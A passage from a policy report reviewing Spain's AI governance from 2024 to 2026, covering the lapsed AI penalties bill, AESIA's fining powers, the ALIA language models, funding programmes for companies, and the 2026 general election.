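The maximum for one serious breach would be €20 million, because 1% of the retailer's turnover is more than €7.5 million. For a small recruitment agency with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum would be €50,000. AESIA would set the amount according to the harm done, the number of people affected, intent and cooperation, among other factors. Admitting responsibility would cut the proposed fine by 25%, and paying early would cut it by another 25%. Doing both would reduce a €400,000 fine to €200,000, but the retailer would have to pay back the discount if it later challenged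 the decision in court.

AESIA would then publish the penalty and the company's name within fifteen working days. If the retailer still did not correct the problem, AESIA could impose repeated fines, each up to 10% of the original.

The draft had let the authority set compensation in this procedure, but the bill did not, so an applicant seeking money would have to make a separate claim, for example for discrimination. The bill also dropped the draft's penalty for employers who fail to tell workers and their representatives about a high-risk system at work. This omission matters less than it may seem, because labour law already gives workers' representatives a right to information about such algorithms and the labour inspectorate kept its powers.

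### The AI omnibus and sexual deepfakes

While the bill was in Congress, the AI omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, changed the EU law that the bill was supposed to enforce. The European Commission had proposed the omnibus in November 2025, largely to simplify the rules and give companies more time to meet the high-risk requirements. Under that proposal, the requirements for Annex III systems would apply by December 2027 at the latest, instead of August 2026. With that delay, the retailer in the example could have avoided a fine until late 2027 even if Congress had passed the bill.

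Spain's main contribution was a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. It proposed the ban, with French support, after a scandal over nude images of women and children created by Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. In mid-March 2026, Spain won backing for including the ban in the reform. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, the EU agreed on 7 May to add two prohibited types of system to the eight already in the AI Act. The ban covers both selling and using such systems.

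The government approved the Spanish bill nineteen days after the EU agreement, but the bill's article on banned systems listed only the original eight prohibitions. AESIA would have become the default supervisor for the new prohibitions, but it could not have imposed fines without a corresponding offence in Spanish law. Congress would therefore probably have had to amend the bill before Spain could punish breaches of the ban it had promoted.

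### What Spain can punish without the law

The AI bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved for the election of 29 November. The dissolution ended 89 government bills and 220 other legislative proposals, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). The next government can reintroduce the same text, but Congress must start the procedure from the beginning. Despite its early start with AESIA, Spain fell behind Germany on the penalties when Germany adopted its implementing law in July 2026.

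A decree-law would be faster. The government can issue one in an urgent case even while parliament is dissolved, subject to approval by the standing committee that acts for Congress. The constitution bars decree-laws from changing electoral law or affecting fundamental rights, so one could restore most of the supervisors and fines but not the three organic provisions.

Without a new law or decree-law, AESIA cannot impose fines under the AI Act. The Act's bans still apply directly, and people can rely on them in court. The European Commission still supervises general-purpose models. Other Spanish authorities can still enforce existing laws. For example, the AEPD can fine a company that processes personal data unlawfully, and the labour inspectorate can act against an employer that breaks labour law.

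The AEPD used its existing powers twice that autumn. In September 2026 it warned a company that planned to use AI to score CVs for recruitment and internal promotion (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). The company had told its staff about the tool but had not yet used it. The AEPD told the company to assess the risks first, carry out a full impact assessment if they were high, and explain clearly to applicants and workers what the tool does. On 6 October the AEPD (2026) announced similar warnings to two town councils that planned to add AI functions to their video surveillance.

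Data protection law therefore covers much of the hiring example, because a CV is personal data. But a developer may break no other law by selling a high-risk system without the technical documentation or conformity assessment that the AI Act will require, and the same may be true of a company that fails to label an artificial video. Spanish authorities cannot fine anyone for these breaches, and a future law could not punish conduct that ended before it took effect.

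## Her stated priorities and what was delivered, September 2024 to December 2026

González Veracruz needed parliament to pass the AI bill, but she could carry out much of the 2024 AI Strategy with her department's own money and staff. In speeches and interviews she said she wanted AI to widen people's rights, make companies more competitive and work well in Spain's languages. Her department delivered the language models and paid companies large sums, though it is often hard to tell how much of that money went to AI.

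### Rights and competitiveness

López set the general direction on 16 October 2024, three weeks after González Veracruz was appointed. He told a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados that the state would drive the digital transition, with companies as its protagonists and people as its beneficiaries. In *España a la vanguardia de la inteligencia artificial*, an article from her first months in the post, González Veracruz gave the state a larger role, arguing that the public administration should lead the change and that the government should build open language models.

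A report by the business association Adigital and Boston Consulting Group put the digital economy at 26% of Spanish GDP in 2024, almost two percentage points more than in 2023. At its launch in May 2025, she credited the growth to "a firm political decision after the pandemic", public investment and good governance, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Spain consolidates its leadership in the digital economy* (2025). She had been in office for only the last three months of 2024, and a figure for the whole digital economy is weak evidence about AI policy.

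She defended multilateral governance of AI at a G20 meeting in Cape Town, as the ministry reported in *España defiende en el G20 Sudáfrica el fortalecimiento del multilateralismo* (2025). The government also gave €3 million to a United Nations AI governance office in Valencia.

She gave the fullest account of her views in March 2026, in De la Llana's *Cybersecurity is not an end in itself* (2026), an interview for a cybersecurity laboratory at the Technical University of Cartagena. She described the government's position as "techno-optimistic", by which she meant developing AI's full potential while limiting its risks. She thought regulation could help the economy by giving innovators legal certainty. Later that month she told a business forum in Madrid that Spain should be the world champion in ethical AI, and that time had proved the government right. At the DigitalES Summit in June, she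 told the technology industry that AI should widen rights and strengthen competitiveness, as Muñoz-Gallego (2026) reported in *González Veracruz impulsa la IA como clave para derechos y competitividad*.

The point about legal certainty is reasonable, but without the AI bill, companies did not know what fines they would face in Spain. González Veracruz nevertheless called AESIA "fully operational" in the March interview.

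The record on rights is also thin. In August 2026 the ministry published a review of its AI policy, the *Atlas de la IA en España*. The chapter on rights lists mostly charters, advisory councils, a survey and international meetings, which give people little they can enforce. The ministry also counted the AI bill and its inventory of public-sector systems as results, though Congress had not passed the bill. The clearest legal gain is the EU ban, which Spain had promoted, on systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

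### ALIA and the case for Spanish-language AI

González Veracruz spoke most ambitiously about ALIA, the family of public language models. In Andorra in October 2025, she argued that a country could not have technological sovereignty without linguistic sovereignty, according to the ministry's *María González Veracruz defends in Andorra "a united position of Europe"* (2025). She said ALIA could put the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking world on equal terms with English-language models.

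One practical reason for this is that about 90% of the text used to train popular models is in English, according to the *Case Study on ALIA* (2026) by OSOR, the European Commission's observatory on open-source software. These models therefore tend to work less well in other languages. Most of the leading commercial models are also closed, so a public body that relies on one cannot inspect it or run it on its own computers.

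Pedro Sánchez presented the first ALIA models in Madrid on 20 January 2025 (eSmartCity, 2025). The strategy had promised the first one for the summer of 2024, before González Veracruz took office. The main model had 40 billion parameters but was only a base model, trained to continue text rather than follow requests. In the following months the developers released a model for classifying text and another for translation.

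González Veracruz announced ALIA-40B Instructed, the conversational version of the model, on 17 December 2025, almost eleven months after the base model came out. She said the government wanted ALIA to strengthen Spain's sovereignty and develop its talent, according to the ministry's *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025).

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center built the models. Its *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a closely related family with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters, which the developers trained from scratch on open-access text in 35 European languages and computer code. In their own tests, the models were competitive with open models of similar size. ALIA-40B was trained on 9.37 trillion tokens (pieces of text), or about 234 per parameter. That is a lot of training for a model of its size, but it makes sense for public services because a well-trained smaller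 model is cheaper to run than a large one.

ALIA fell short of the strategy's plan for models with up to 170 billion parameters. In June 2026 its main model still had 40 billion, and OSOR noted that ALIA did not match the largest commercial models in scale or general ability. It had not reached the equal terms González Veracruz had spoken of. ALIA is better suited to narrower tasks, such as translating documents or explaining an official form.

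The ministry's figures on language are also not entirely clear. The strategy's 20% target for the training material covered Spanish and the co-official languages together, but the *Atlas* claims at least 20% for the co-official languages alone. That would be remarkable for languages with far less written text than Spanish, so the claim may just be a loose description of the original target.

ALIA was cheap, with an initial investment of €10.1 million according to El Periódico de Ceuta, which matches OSOR's figure of about €10 million for the development phase. In July 2025 the government also authorised up to €5 million over three years for an agreement with the Basque government to improve the models' Basque, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno autoriza destinar hasta 5 millones de euros* (2025).

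It is unclear how many people use ALIA. In June 2026 the government was testing about 19 uses of AI in public administration, OSOR reported. The tax authorities were exploring tools based on ALIA, and a project called Cardiomentor was adapting it to help family doctors detect heart failure early. Two months later the ministry listed town councils, the Alhambra and the tax agency as places with ALIA "use cases", a term that can cover anything from a trial to a widely used service. Neither document gives a number of users.

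González Veracruz's department also asked the public to help make ALIA-40B Instructed safer and less biased through a challenge. More than 1,000 people took part, the ministry reported in *More than 1,000 people collaborate in the challenge to align ALIA* (2026). Amazon's cloud business was one of the partners. Anyone can download ALIA and run it elsewhere, so Spain does not depend on Amazon to use it, which matters for a project about sovereignty.

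ALIA's funding phase ran until the end of June 2026, and the department was still defining the next one that month. Without a new funding phase, the models will quickly become outdated.

### Support for companies

Most Spanish companies are small, and González Veracruz often said the state should help them adopt AI. On 17 March 2026 she announced €40 million for this purpose, as the ministry reported in *El Gobierno invertirá 40 millones de euros* (2026). Red.es, the public body she chairs, would fund business associations and technology centres to develop at least 30 uses of AI and turn them into at least 15 general models that other small firms could adapt. These partners had to pay at least 20% of their projects' costs.

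The idea is sensible, because a small olive-oil producer is unlikely to develop its own AI system but might use one that its trade association had already tested. But each agreement could receive up to €12 million, so three at the maximum could take €36 million of the €40 million. The benefit for other companies depends heavily, then, on whether a few partners produce tools that work outside their own projects.

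The ministry's *Atlas* gives these figures for the larger programmes up to August 2026:

| Programme | Amount | What the ministry reports |
|---|---|---|
| Kit Digital and Kit Consulting | Nearly €4 billion in grants | More than a million grants for digital tools and advice, including AI |
| RedIA and RedIA Salud | €180 million "mobilised" | Development and testing of AI in real conditions, partly in health care |
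| AI value chains | €105 million invested | More than 200 business projects, mostly by small firms |
| Research missions | €50 million "mobilised" | Five consortia, in areas such as health, food and energy |
| RETECH IA | More than €245 million invested | 13 projects with regional governments |
| Data spaces | About €300 million "mobilised" | 300 projects in 18 sectors |

Kit Digital is by far the best known of these, and González Veracruz regularly cited it as a success. In May 2025 she said it had supported more than 680,000 small and medium-sized firms. But it started in 2022, and because it also pays for ordinary tools such as websites and electronic invoicing, the nearly €4 billion cannot count as spending on AI.

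"Mobilised" is also vague, since it can mean money the government has spent, promised or attracted from others. For example, Spain put €700 million into a European fund for growing technology companies. The ministry reports that this public-private investment has mobilised more than €10 billion, with France and Germany among the other large contributors. Without audited spending figures for each part of the 2024 AI Strategy, nobody outside the government can say how much of its €1.5 billion reached companies.

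About one in five Spanish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The ministry cites 20.3% from Eurostat and 21.1% from Spain's statistics institute. These figures don't show how many firms adopted AI because of a grant.

In July 2026 González Veracruz visited Lorca, in her home region, and highlighted more than €9 million of government investment in digitalising businesses there, according to Murcia.com's *María González Veracruz destaca en Lorca la inversión* (2026).

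Jesús Herrero, the director-general of Red.es, which manages many of these programmes, was more cautious shortly before the election. He defended Spain's progress on connectivity and digital public services but warned of shortcomings in AI and skills, according to El Español's *Jesús Herrero (PSOE) reivindica el avance digital de España ante una legislatura* (2026).

### Computing and data

The EU chose supercomputing centres in Barcelona and Galicia for two of its first "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to computing power, data and technical help. González Veracruz cited both as examples of digital sovereignty. The Barcelona centre will have six units for particular sectors, such as health and tourism, where small firms can try out AI. These were still under development in August 2026. The ministry had also put more than €63 million into the national supercomputing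 network.

Spain was bidding for one of the EU's much larger "gigafactories", which could cost more than €4 billion in public and private money. The ministry called this a candidacy in August, but a few days later López was treating it as secured, according to El Español's *A Óscar López le "sobra ambición digital"* (2026). The article criticised him for not explaining exactly how European funds were being used, and accused the government of backing away from Sánchez's promise of a chip factory. In reply to the general charge, López defended the government's push on AI and said Spain had digital ambition to spare, which does not answer the question about the funds. The criticism applies mainly to him and the telecommunications secretariat, not to González Veracruz.

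That secretariat's data-centre measures, due by the end of 2024, were also late. In October 2026 López still hoped to approve a decree on data centres before the election, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno espera aprobar "en breve" y antes del 29N* (2026).

González Veracruz remained responsible for data policy. In her March 2026 interview she argued that many AI projects disappoint because companies have prepared their data badly or fail to fit the system into their work, not because the algorithm is poor. Her solution was data spaces, in which organisations share data under common rules, and which she called the "fertiliser" for AI.

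The projects had to move fast because the EU's deadline for meeting the targets of its recovery fund was 31 August 2026. A BOE (2026) notice that she signed on 8 June made that the new end date for the demonstration projects, and a second BOE notice set the same date for the wider programme of sectoral data spaces. A data space is useful only if its members keep adding data, so the results will depend on how many continue without the grants.

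### Jobs and skills

González Veracruz's message on work changed with her audience. In the March interview, De la Llana asked about graduates without experience and older people whom AI might leave behind. González Veracruz pointed to training and new jobs. Citing the Cotec Foundation, she said Spain had created 494,000 jobs in its most technological sectors since 2013, almost half of them in 2020 or later. This shows strong demand for technical workers, but it is little guide to the prospects of a translator or an administrative assistant.

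She spoke more about protection at the UGT union's offices in Murcia on 23 October 2026, five weeks before the election. She called AI's effect on employment one of the labour market's great challenges and said that regulating it was a priority, according to UGT Región de Murcia's *La IA y su impacto en el empleo* (2026). She also defended the government's labour reform and minimum wage increases, and accused the right of wanting a "chainsaw" model of cuts.

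The AI bill did not fully match this message, because the government had dropped the draft's penalty for employers who do not tell workers about a high-risk system. The measures she cited at the union event were about employment in general.

She also used a local example, the Quantix centre in Murcia for designing secure chips. The government was investing €19.6 million, and companies a further €20 million. In March she said she expected an economic impact of €793 million over five years, about twenty times the investment. This forecast was very optimistic, because the centre did not yet have a location.

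One €200 million training programme, which she highlighted in the interview, offers free courses in digital skills and AI to lawyers, health workers, engineers and other professionals. It aims to train up to 80,000 people but had reached 10,899 by August 2026, according to the *Atlas*. The ministry had also provided €120 million for 374 four-year research contracts and €16 million for 20 university chairs in AI.

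The ministry also reports 2,972 courses under a training scheme for workers and the self-employed, at a cost of almost €3 billion. That would be about €1 million per course, which is hard to believe, so at least one of the numbers must refer to something else.

### Children and severe risks

In her March 2026 speech, González Veracruz said that AI should above all help create safe digital environments that protect people. The government's main proposal for children was a separate bill that would have kept under-16s off social networks, with effective age checks and compulsory parental controls. It was still in parliament in August 2026, and any government bill that had not passed lapsed when parliament was dissolved in October.

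She said less about severe risks from advanced AI. When De la Llana asked whether AI could threaten the security of people and companies, she said it could. She compared AI to the arrival of the internet and called for cybersecurity measures, clear rules and international cooperation against fraudulent use. She did not discuss AI escaping human control or being used to cause mass casualties.

López used more dramatic language. In May 2026 he said that the world could not live "on assisted breathing" after learning that an AI had discovered vulnerabilities in the financial system (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026). By September he was telling people not to fear innovation, though he still wanted to control the risks (El Plural, *Óscar López pone límites a la IA pero pide no tenerle miedo*, 2026).

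The 2024 AI Strategy had planned for AESIA to work with the British and American safety institutes on dangerous AI, but the *Atlas* does not mention this work. It lists an expert forum at AESIA that discusses future challenges, and notes that Madrid hosted the first meeting of the UN's scientific panel on AI. These may help governments understand the risks, but they do not replace testing the models.

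### Plan IA360 and the election

Sánchez announced Plan IA360 on 21 September 2026. He presented it as a twelve-month programme of specific actions to help the economy benefit from AI while putting people's safety first (La Moncloa, *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360*, 2026). He also called for a national agreement on using AI responsibly. González Veracruz had spoken of a "360 vision" for business in March. Her AI directorate would normally carry out much of a national AI plan.

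The same day, Arrilucea (2026) wrote in *La UE planea convertir décadas de datos personales en combustible* that the plan ignored data protection just as a leaked EU document proposed giving technology companies easier access to personal data for AI. Experts he consulted found the plan vague. The data protection complaint became more serious the next month, when the AI bill lapsed and left Spanish authorities more dependent on data protection law.

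The plan was also hard to carry out because most of its twelve months fell after the election, and a new government would have no obligation to continue it. El Español reported that the PSOE's campaign promised more help for small firms, a stronger technology industry and stricter rules for large platforms.

The conservative People's Party (PP) won the election on 29 November and has an absolute majority with Vox, a party further to the right, according to *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (Europa Press, 2026). *Claves del 29N* (Flores, Gutiérrez and Galán, 2026) explains that both the PP and the PSOE have lost support since 2023, but PP leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo will be able to govern.

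The result did not by itself remove González Veracruz from her post. She was appointed by royal decree, and under the constitution an outgoing government stays in office until the next one takes over. New ministers usually choose their own secretaries of state. An outgoing government cannot send bills to parliament, so Feijóo will decide whether to revive the AI bill. Unlike Sánchez's coalition, the PP and Vox together have enough votes to pass it as an organic law.
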